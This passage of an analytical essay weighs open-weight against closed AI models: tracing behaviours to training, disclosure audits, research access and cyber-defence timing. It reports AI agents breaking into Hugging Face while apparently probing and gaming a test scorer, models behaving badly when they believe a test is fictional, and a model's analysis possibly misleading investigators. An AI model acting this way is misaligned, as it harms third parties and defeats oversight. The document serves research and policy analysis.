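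Researchers could also deliberately contaminate a fully open model such as OLMo. They would resume pretraining two copies from a late checkpoint, add the MATH-500 problems to only one copy's data, and then train both with random rewards. If only the contaminated copy improved on MATH-500, that would be strong evidence that contamination can produce the effect, but it wouldn't prove that contamination caused it in Qwen.

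Shao and colleagues hoped that OLMo's open data would help others find where reasoning habits come from, but OLMo 2 hardly responded to spurious rewards in their experiments. The training data of the model that has the behaviour are secret, so outsiders can search only the data of a model that mostly lacks it.

### What researchers have learned from checkpoints

Fully open models have been more useful for finding out when abilities and mechanisms appear. Four recent studies relied on published checkpoints, new models trained from scratch, or both.

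Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* whether different models acquire skills in the same order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 that chain simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 checkpoints from each of ten models on these tasks. The models had 410 million to 13 billion weights and came from OLMo, Pythia and LLM360, another project that publishes fully open models. For each task, they recorded each model's first checkpoint to pass a fixed accuracy threshold.

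The orders were similar. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64, where 1 means an identical order. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic came late. In 54 of 76 cases, a chained task appeared no earlier than the simple tasks it was built from.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because any model should learn easy tasks before hard ones. The agreement also dropped substantially when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed one. But two LLM360 models had a correlation of 0.87 even though one had trained on much more code than the other. The mixture of training data may matter less for the order of basic skills than expected. If so, open models can give a rough idea of when such skills appear in a model with secret data. The tasks were too simple to show whether the same is true of skills such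 as building a cyberattack.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) asked a similar question about how models predict ordinary words. They trained 18 models of three designs on the same text and saved 73 checkpoints of each, 1,314 in all. They also included published models, which brought the analysis to 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion weights.

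The researchers compared each model's predictions with counts of word sequences in the text it had trained on. Early in training, the predictions mostly followed how common each word was. Next they followed which word usually came after the previous one, then after the previous two, and so on. The same phases appeared in all three designs. Word frequency, these sequence counts and similarity in meaning to the surrounding words together explained up to 98% of the variation in the predicted probabilities. The researchers couldn't have counted the sequences in Qwen's training text.

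In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tried to predict when induction heads form. An induction head is an attention head that copies earlier patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. These heads form abruptly and very early in pretraining.

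They trained models with 50 to 350 million weights from scratch, varying the number of text sequences per update, $B$, and the length of each sequence in tokens, $C$. They also used Pythia models, which extended the range to 7 billion weights. The heads appeared after about

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

tokens, where $T$ is a constant of roughly 574,000. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, that gives about 46 million tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986, and the size of the model made no significant difference. The timing of this mechanism therefore seems to depend on the training settings, which nobody could read off the finished weights.

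The formula also shows why the choice of checkpoints matters. Pythia trained on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, so its induction heads should appear after about 820 million tokens, or 390 updates. Its regular checkpoints start too late to show this, but ten extra ones from early in training cover it. Aoyama and colleagues found that no other model family had public checkpoints early enough. OLMo, for example, is fully open, but its first checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens.

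*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) questioned whether the first correct answer is a good sign of when a model learned something. A language model's last step, the readout, uses a table of weights to turn the final activations into a score for each possible next token. Because the model has to learn this table too, an early checkpoint might hold the right information in its activations and still give the wrong answer.

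For example, an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B continued the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are". When the researchers kept its activations but replaced its readout with the finished model's, "are" scored higher. Probes on the activations of Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B also detected whether the subject was singular or plural before the models' answers showed it. Most of the readout's reorganisation happened between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through Pythia's pretraining. The study also covered OLMo 2 7B and a version of Pythia with 160 million weights.

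To test whether the readout caused the delay, they trained small models with 31 million weights on the start of Pythia's data, in the original order, and changed only how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed the gap sooner and hardly affected the final loss, though they trained each model only once. The finding resembles that of Park and colleagues, whose image generators could draw small blue circles before ordinary prompts could produce them. It probably doesn't invalidate the order that Liu, Sun and colleagues found, because Pythia's readout reorganises within about the first 3 billion tokens, before most of the checkpoints they used.

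All four studies show when a skill or mechanism appeared, but none traces one to particular documents, which would also require searching the training data and retraining the model.

### How much developers disclose

*DAVINCI-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into closed, open-weight and fully open tiers. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek are in the open-weight tier because their developers keep most details of the data and the course of training secret.

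Qin and colleagues think that even fully open releases usually leave out the experiments behind the developers' choices. With their own 3-billion-weight model, they published the results of more than 200 comparison runs, including failures. They have an interest in making such experiments sound important, but the runs are useful for tracing behaviour to its source. Each one shows what happened when the developers changed the data or the settings, so an outsider may not have to repeat the experiment.

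The best evidence on trends is an audit in Islam and Zaman's *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which checked 41 releases or groups of releases from 17 model families against 24 requirements for disclosing how a developer pretrained a model. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.2 requirements on average and at most 10. The 14 fully open or reproducible entries met 16.1 on average and at least 14. Part of this gap arises because the audit used access to data and code both to sort the models and to score them.

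The table gives the scores for the ten families with more than one release in the audit.

| Family | Score out of 24, oldest release first |
|---|---|
| Llama | 10, 6, 8 |
| Falcon | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Phi | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| Gemma | 5, 5, 4 |
| Qwen | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 |
| OLMo (fully open) | 15, 17, 17 |
| K2 (fully open) | 17, 15 |
| Marin (fully open) | 16, 16 |

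From one release to the next, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. In five of the seven open-weight families, the latest release scored lower than the first. This is weak evidence of a general decline, because a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur about a third of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. But the audit shows no sign that open-weight developers are becoming more open about pretraining, and DeepSeek's score has halved.

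A total score can also hide changes in what a developer discloses. Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 2 because Meta described its data processing better. But the report on the first Llama listed its seven data sources and the share of each, and later reports contain nothing equivalent. That list is probably more useful than a better description of processing to someone tracing a behaviour to its training data.

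Qwen 2.5, the model family in the dispute over random rewards, scored 3. None of the 41 entries met the requirement to report how far the training data overlap with the tests, which is the information most needed to settle that dispute. To meet it, a developer has to report the overlap for every capability test it publishes, and some developers do report it for selected tests.

Islam and Zaman chose their sample by hand. An AI model scored it first, and both of them checked every decision. A lower score means only that the newer model's documents don't cover something, not that the developer withdrew it. Islam and Zaman also left out post-training, which matters for tracing because the fault that Xiao and Aranguri traced in OLMo 2 came from its preference data.

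### Which sources the weights can reveal

Outsiders can establish a model's internal mechanism with the weights alone. Secret training data limit only how they interpret what they find. For example, it may be unclear whether certain layers are recalling memorised answers.

Weights are sometimes enough to identify the training stage in which a behaviour arose. Shao and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math themselves, so they know that the model already wrote code and that their training made it do so more often. Without checkpoints from Alibaba's training, they can't tell when the model acquired this behaviour.

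Weights help least in tracing a behaviour to the training data. If a model can recite a text it is very unlikely to have guessed, that text or a close copy was almost certainly in its training data. This test works for distinctive passages such as competition problems, but not for a habit the model may have picked up from millions of ordinary pages. Failure to recite a text also doesn't show that it was absent from the training data. Nobody outside Alibaba can identify the documents from which Qwen2.5-Math learned to write code it couldn't run, or show that removing them would have prevented the behaviour.

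Alibaba could answer part of the contamination question without publishing its training text. It could search the text for the 500 problems and report how many appear. Outsiders would have to trust the result unless Alibaba let some of them run the search.

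## Whether controlled access to closed models could do the same work

Letting a few outsiders search Qwen's training text would be a form of controlled access, and some people think the same approach would work for whole models. They argue that a developer can support research without publishing the model by giving vetted outsiders what a particular study needs, and can widen access later if the evidence supports it.

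None of the tracing methods described earlier requires a researcher to have her own copy of the model. The developer's server could send her the activations for a probe, or change them during a run so that she can patch or steer the model. The developer could also retrain the model for her without the suspect data, on hardware that few universities can afford. Researchers could learn more through controlled access than from most open-weight releases, since a company that won't publish its training data might still let them search it. The company can also end a researcher's access if she misuses it.

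### What a research service would have to offer

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers to find out what access they need. They sorted this access into five kinds. The last column applies each kind to the flattering chatbot.

| Kind of access | What it includes | What a researcher could do |
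|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Automated prompts, token probabilities, choice of sampling method | Measure which prompts make praise more likely |
| Fine-tuning | Training on examples or by reinforcement learning | Test how easily further training removes the flattery |
| Inspecting | Weights, activations, gradients | Train a probe |
| Modifying | Changes to weights or activations | Patch or steer the model |
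| Background materials | Training data, checkpoints, related models, details of training | Search for fawning text, or find when the flattery began |

Limited access led researchers to drop some projects, including work on behaviour that only the most capable models show. Other researchers could observe a behaviour but couldn't explain it, because the developer hadn't said how it trained the model. Most tests of what models can do required only sampling, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability researchers often needed to both inspect and modify the model.

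Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs". The core features would be more information about each model and its pretraining data, token probabilities, fine-tuning, families of related models, and versions that stay available after newer ones come out. Keeping old versions available would address the complaint that closed models change from day to day. But researchers couldn't run probes or patching experiments with these features alone, because they don't include direct access to inspect or modify a model's internals. Bucknall and Trager thought such access might become important once interpretability methods matured.

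A researcher who can read all of a closed model's weights can copy them, which is one reason for caution about granting full access. A service could instead run her code inside the model and return only the results. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British security think tank RUSI, covers the risks of giving outside evaluators access to closed models and ways to reduce them.

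### Widening access in stages

Thinking Machines Lab proposes that developers of powerful models open them gradually, with options such as a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. At each step, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The company argues that defenders have to work with capable models to learn how to protect against them, but that wider access also adds people who could misuse them. It warns that developers must move through the stages quickly, or what the defenders learn will be out of date. A model that is too risky to publish today may become safe enough later, as defences improve.

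Researchers can use a monitored API to find out when a chatbot flatters people. Hosted fine-tuning was enough to discover emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and researchers can use it to make similar discoveries. A vetted security team with early access can look for flaws in its own software before attackers have the same model. None of these options includes the activations or the training data, so developers would have to provide those too for controlled access to help much in tracing behaviour to its sources.

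The two proposals also have different aims. Bucknall and Trager want to make research possible while the weights stay private, whereas Thinking Machines Lab sees controlled access as a step towards publishing the weights.

### An odd habit traced to a reward

Staff at a closed-model developer can have every kind of access in the table, and their findings give some idea of what outsiders miss. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a training reward.

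ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response as in other ChatGPT responses. OpenAI had used a reward during reinforcement learning to encourage this personality. Its staff compared answers to the same problem with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the reward tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

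This didn't explain why goblins also appeared when nobody had chosen the Nerdy personality. Staff tracked the habit through training and found that as creature words became more common with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Many creature words also appeared in the example answers OpenAI used to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspects a loop in which the reward made goblins more frequent, some of the model's answers became training examples, and training on those examples strengthened the habit.

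OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so OpenAI also gave Codex, its coding tool, an instruction discouraging the model from mentioning goblins. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, people speculated about the instruction for days before the company explained it.

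Outsiders can check part of this account. They can count mentions of goblins, and OpenAI published a command that runs Codex without the instruction. But they can't examine the reward or the example answers, where OpenAI found the source. OpenAI also didn't report retraining a model with only the reward removed to see whether the mentions of goblins went away. Xiao and Aranguri ran a test of that kind when they traced the fault in OLMo 2 to its preference data. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the published evidence for it is weaker than theirs, even though OpenAI had far more to work with.

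### Reading words that Claude has not written

Anthropic's researchers have used their access to look for mechanisms. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for listing the words a model is ready to say at a given moment, whether or not it says them.

For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would change the final layer's activations, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts, which gave one table of numbers, $J_\ell$, for each layer $\ell$. The averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from effects that depend on a particular prompt. To read the activations $h_\ell$, they computed

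$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here norm rescales the numbers, $W_U$ is the model's own readout table, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The list contains the tokens with the highest probabilities.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the list. When the researchers swapped it for "French" inside the model, Claude named French as the passage's language and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but still continued the passage in Spanish. When they suppressed these representations generally, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with multi-step reasoning. They compare this to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which a small part of what the brain processes becomes available to many of its systems at once.

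The method can also help identify the training stage at which a behaviour arises. Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model with its post-trained version and found that only in the post-trained version did reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appear while the model was still processing the user's message.

In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the list, and suppressing them brought out malicious behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise shown. An auditor with only an API would have seen just the good behaviour, so controlled access that only allows sampling could give outsiders false confidence in a model.

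### METR's six days at OpenAI

Outsiders have sometimes seen much more than an API shows. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking the ExploitGym hacking test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Outsiders wouldn't have had this prototype even if OpenAI published the weights of every model it released, so they needed the company's permission to study what had happened.

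Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. They spoke with nine of OpenAI's researchers and used roughly $400,000 in free API credits, but METR took no payment.

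Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string, but many were given tasks that were impossible as set. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the string for any task. But their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI's scorer did not do this. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked.

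METR's version corrected OpenAI's first account, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had summarised as a break-in to steal the test's solutions. The evidence for METR's version was in private reasoning and messages that nobody could have obtained through an API.

However, METR couldn't run the prototype. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators couldn't, for example, give it only solvable tasks to see whether it still attacked. The seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on in advance also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR had argued in late July that such investigations should cover training. Its report explains well what the agents were trying to do, but it doesn't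 identify the training data, training stage or internal mechanism behind their behaviour.

METR also depended on OpenAI for its data. At first it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied a broader set of 1,196. The investigators then looked for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Because many transcripts were incomplete, they put the share they had at a bit over 90%. METR says it revised its report significantly after each return visit, so relying on OpenAI's first selection could have left it with a much poorer account.

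There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR found errors in the model's analysis and couldn't rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent when METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that OpenAI had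 twice let the investigators return. The agreed questions seem a bigger limitation than the redactions, because the investigators couldn't answer questions they weren't allowed to ask.

### When the developer refuses

Developers sometimes cooperate on more than incidents. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) worked on ways to measure whether a model behaves well only to earn reward, and six of the eight researchers came from Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, also an outside organisation, assessed OpenAI's analysis of its own training mistake and mostly agreed with it. In both cases, OpenAI wanted the work done or at least didn't object to it.

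Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, had less success with Anthropic. On 10 August 2026 he asked the company about several security incidents involving its models, and it replied two weeks later. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic hadn't released the logs he asked for or fully answered most of his questions. One question was how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment.

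Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this without the logs. He is right, although a company may have good reasons not to publish raw logs, which could reveal other organisations' weaknesses. Showing them to an investigator in confidence would avoid that problem. Anthropic had agreed to an independent review by METR, and Casar asked it to publish METR's findings in full.

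Open weights would have let outsiders rebuild the tests and watch what the models did without needing Anthropic's help, though they wouldn't have produced the logs either.

The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between what a company's employees and outsiders can use may grow over time. OpenAI's prototype is an extreme example, because outsiders first learned of it from the damage it did.

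### Whether findings carry over between models

If a company refuses access, outsiders can study an open model and hope that the results also hold for the closed one. The J-lens offers a rare direct comparison, though in the opposite direction, from a closed model to an open one. Anthropic sent an early draft to Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind. He and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and he described the results in his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

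| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Concepts expressed in different languages | Carried over |
| Text with typing errors | Carried over |
| Changing what the model reports by swapping concepts | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Facts that take two steps to recall | Unclear |
| Planning a line of poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic in several steps | Failed |

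The test on two-step facts looked like a success but proved little. To complete "The capital of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first retrieve France and then Paris. If swapping France for another country inside the model changes the answer to match, the model probably used France as a step. This swap worked in Qwen, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the facts were too easy, and that France and Paris are so closely related inside the model that changing one partly changes the other.

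He thinks the failures could come from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen's weaker abilities. A model that can't do a sum without writing out the steps has no hidden steps for the lens to find. Size could therefore limit what researchers can find in an open model, even when the method works. Nanda's team also tried the lens on a Qwen model with 397 billion weights. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, though they didn't check it thoroughly.

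The open model also led to a new finding, which Nanda calls preliminary. Qwen's vocabulary includes some Chinese phrases as single tokens, and some that mean "what does this mean?" appeared in the list when the model read ambiguous sentences. Pushing the activations away from those phrases made Qwen miss puns more often. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar representations, which the lens would miss because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Anthropic could look for them in Claude by another method.

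Other findings have carried over unevenly between models. Emergent misalignment appeared in both closed and open models, but it was weaker in most of the open ones. Training with random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math but did little for Llama or OLMo 2, so a result can fail to carry over even between open models of similar size. Grosse and colleagues also found that patterns of influence change with model size, which is another reason to doubt that a finding in one model will hold in another.

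For safety, it matters whether findings from open models also hold in the strongest closed models, and usually only the developers of those models can test that. They have little reason to publish failed replications of other people's results, so the known cases probably make findings seem to carry over to closed models more reliably than they do.

Large open models could narrow the gap, but they are hard to run. Just holding Kimi K3 in memory at one byte per weight would take 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Nanda's team needed eight for about an hour to build a rough lens for the 397-billion-weight model. Hosted services help, such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project that runs open-weight models on shared machines and lets researchers read and change their activations remotely. It resembles the research API that Bucknall and Trager wanted, including the ability to inspect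 and modify models.

Tools can be easier to share than findings. Anthropic has published a version of its circuit tracer that works on open-weight models. The software maps which internal features influence one another as a model answers a prompt. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, hosts such maps and J-lens readouts. Outsiders can learn the same methods as Anthropic's staff but can't apply them to Claude.

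### Comparing the options

| Option | Cost to the researcher | Independence | Whether others can repeat the work | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Low | The developer can block users | Until the developer changes the model | Behaviour of released models |
| Research API | Low, since the developer runs the machines | The developer approves people and projects | Only approved people, while the version lasts | Behaviour, and mechanism if the developer offers it |
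| Investigation on site | High for both sides | The developer agrees the questions and may redact | Only by a new invitation | Unreleased models and records of incidents |
| Open weights | Low for small models, high for the largest | No permission needed | Yes | Mechanism in published models |
| Fully open model | As for open weights, plus any retraining | No permission needed | Yes | Mechanism, training stage and data, mostly in smaller models |

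A well-designed research API could probably replace open weights for most experiments on mechanisms, and with access to the training data it could do more. It is harder to secure outsiders' right to investigate questions the developer would rather avoid. Experiments are also difficult to repeat if the developer retires the model, as OpenAI did with its prototype.

Outside authority could make researchers' access less dependent on developers' consent. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests letting a neutral third party make some access decisions, and says that governments could require developers to let outsiders study any model deployed at scale. That requirement wouldn't have covered OpenAI's prototype, which the company never deployed to the public. One of METR's LessWrong readers proposed that the law instead require an investigation after any sufficiently severe incident, much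 as American investigators have access to the wreckage after a plane crash. Such a law would cover unreleased models, but only after one had done serious harm.

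## Whether earlier discovery leaves people safer

People who agree that publishing weights speeds up the discovery of hidden abilities can still disagree about whether this is good. Some may think society should learn what AI models can do as early as possible. Others may reply that early knowledge is of little use if attackers get the ability at the same time as everyone else.

### The argument for finding out early

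Discovering an overhang early causes less surprise than discovering it late. Suppose a harness adds 20 points to any model's score on some task. Without it, this year's best model scores 30 and next year's will score 50. If somebody invents the harness this year, the best score rises to 50 now and to 70 next year. If nobody invents it until next year's model is out, the best score rises from 30 to 50 and then quickly to 70. The final score is the same, but people have less time to adjust in the second case.

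People also take too few precautions with a model they underestimate. A company decides how carefully to guard its weights partly by considering what a thief could do with them. Governments respond to what they believe models can do. Officials have more to learn from published results than researchers who use the models every day do.

Publishing results can also speed up AI progress, because investors and engineers read them too. Supporters of early discovery reply that the easy improvements run out, so progress made now partly replaces progress that would have come later. Suppose that speeding up by one day now slows progress by $r$ days later, and that a later day of preparation is worth $v$ times as much as one now, because researchers will have more advanced systems to study. The net benefit, in today's days, is

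$$r v - 1$$

If $r$ is 0.5 and $v$ is 2, the gain and the loss cancel out. Raising $v$ to 3 gives a net gain of half a day, but if $r$ is only 0.2, the same $v$ gives a net loss of 0.4 days. Nobody has measured either number, so the argument about timing could support either conclusion. The argument about precautions seems stronger.

However, this is a case for publishing what models can do, and an evaluator can publish that without anyone releasing the weights. Open weights add to what is published only when outsiders find abilities the developer missed or kept quiet about. If somebody would soon have tried the method anyway, a tester who tries it first in a controlled setting gives a useful warning and adds little risk. Otherwise, she may create the problem she is warning about.

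Researchers disagree about whether the overhang has grown or shrunk since GPT-4. Those who think it has shrunk, or at least stayed level, point out that companies now use reinforcement learning to draw out the abilities that are easiest to reach. Those who think it is still large reply that companies move on to the next model before anyone has fully studied the last one. Companies have also put much more work into training models to program than into training them to operate a web browser or run a small shop, and models may have more hidden ability in the neglected areas.

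A good test of overhang would be to improve the best models of 18 months ago as much as possible and see whether they could match today's. GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 show that a large overhang can still exist in one base model, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend. A large overhang makes early discovery more valuable, but it also means that attackers can gain more from a published model, so the size of the overhang alone doesn't favour either side.

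### Preparation time

A warning helps only if people can still act on it, and developers cannot withdraw an open model once they have published it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as "preparation time", when defenders can use the best closed models before open models offer similar abilities without the same safeguards. In cybersecurity, the lag is four to seven months, as described earlier.

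Let $L$ be the time between a closed model first having an ability and attackers being able to use an open model that has it. Let $d$ be the time it takes defenders to learn of the ability, and $R$ the time they then need to respond. The time they have to spare is

$$S = L - d - R$$

If $L$ is five months, $d$ is one month and $R$ is three, defenders finish a month early. If people first notice the ability in a model that anyone can already download, $L$ may be close to zero, and the same defenders would finish about four months late.

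Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best example of preparation time in use. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders with access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software through the project. Anthropic announced the model in April. *GLM-5.3*, from the German site KIberblick, reports that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, and that it did nearly as well as Mythos Preview in one of Anthropic's tests. The defenders therefore had less than five months before those weights were public. Anthropic's count doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities the affected organisations had fixed by then.

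Glasswing supports the argument for early discovery, but the discovery came from a closed model. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, defenders would have learned of the ability just as early but had no head start on attackers.

Governments may also waste the time that earlier discovery gives them. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from making cyber threats much worse. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

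In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander argues that societies usually dislike preparing for a threat but react strongly once it has done some harm. He would therefore put political effort into early restrictions only where waiting for the first harm would be too late. He doesn't think hacking with open models meets that condition. It might cause billions of dollars in damage, but he expects governments to step in long before the internet collapses.

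### Hugging Face's investigation

The break-in at Hugging Face gave open models a chance to help a defender. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff then needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the attacker had done. They first sent it through commercial APIs to closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker.

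Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines to reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They wrote that this took hours instead of the usual days. The attack data and the stolen credentials never left the company's systems.

In this case, a model anyone can download helped a defender in an emergency when the closed models the defender tried did not. Hugging Face makes money from open models, so it has an interest in the story, but its account is specific and plausible.

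This case is weaker evidence about early discovery, because reading logs was not a hidden ability that outsiders had uncovered in GLM-5.2. Providers could also fix much of the problem by giving verified investigators a version with fewer restrictions. Stolen credentials would still leave the customer's machines, unless the provider licensed a closed model to run there.

The case also doesn't show how open models affect attackers, because the agents that broke in came from OpenAI. Hugging Face didn't know this when it published its account on 16 July. Five days later, in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, took the incident as proof that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". A supporter of closed models could reply that every attacker gets the same access. CAISI found that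 GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help build exploits, so criminals can also use the permissiveness that made the model useful to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. But Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, cited the experience on social media as a reason not to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform.

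### The two-week delay for GLM-5.3

While Z.ai was withholding GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added several protections, including screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks.

The screening and monitoring work only if whoever runs the model keeps them on. Refusal training stays in the downloaded weights, but it seems to have achieved little. The model refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests, according to The Straits Times, and Fasano and colleagues found its safeguards easy to get around. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would use or modify the model once it was public.

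Axios reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. If the claim is right, these findings help defenders. But Z.ai published the figure on the day it announced the delay, so the flaws were not found during the two weeks. The figure also covers several models.

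The delay shows that the developer of an open model can notice a dangerous ability, announce it and give some defenders access first, but two weeks may not have been enough. A partner might find a flaw on the third day and write a patch by the tenth, but many organisations take weeks or months to install patches. Z.ai also set the length of the delay before testing was over, and nobody outside the company knows what result, if any, would have stopped the release.

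In Z.ai's defence, a longer delay would have left out the small security teams and volunteer open-source maintainers it says it wanted to help. Z.ai argues that they should have such tools too, not just the few organisations that closed-model companies approve. But the hardware requirements limit this benefit. KIberblick puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. For maintainers without such machines, Z.ai's offer to scan their code with one of its models is probably worth more than the weights, and it could have made that offer without publishing the weights.

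### Attackers against defenders

If attackers and defenders have the same model, the outcome depends partly on whether they find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and the defenders use the model to find and fix 16. If the attackers find only the same 16, they have nothing left to exploit. If they have an independent 80% chance of finding each flaw, they have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one of the remaining four. Real results presumably fall between these cases, and attackers who modify the model may find flaws that the original misses. The defenders also have to finish first, because attackers can exploit any of the 16 flaws they find before it is patched.

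This is the best argument for the reply in Nvidia's letter. Its signatories wrote that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect and respond to threats. A defender with a much weaker model would miss flaws that an attacker's model could find.

Defenders need a comparable model, but attackers don't have to get it at the same time. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries about what criminals could do with capable agents they run privately, which no company can monitor or cut off. He thinks these agents could help at many stages of an attack, so criminals may not be held back much by using agents that find fewer bugs than the best closed model.

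There is little public evidence of the harm so far. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to *GLM-5.3* on the Spanish-language blog Donweb. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster. But developers have no record of how people use models they run privately, and victims often can't tell what an attacker used. Hugging Face had 17,000 logged events and still couldn't identify the model behind them. The Axios report on GLM-5.3 mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, but doesn't say which model they ran on.

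Reassuring test results can also go out of date quickly. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm over open models might be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 had not achieved the most serious kind of break-in on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. A month later, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had built complete exploits on the same benchmark.

### Why biology may be different

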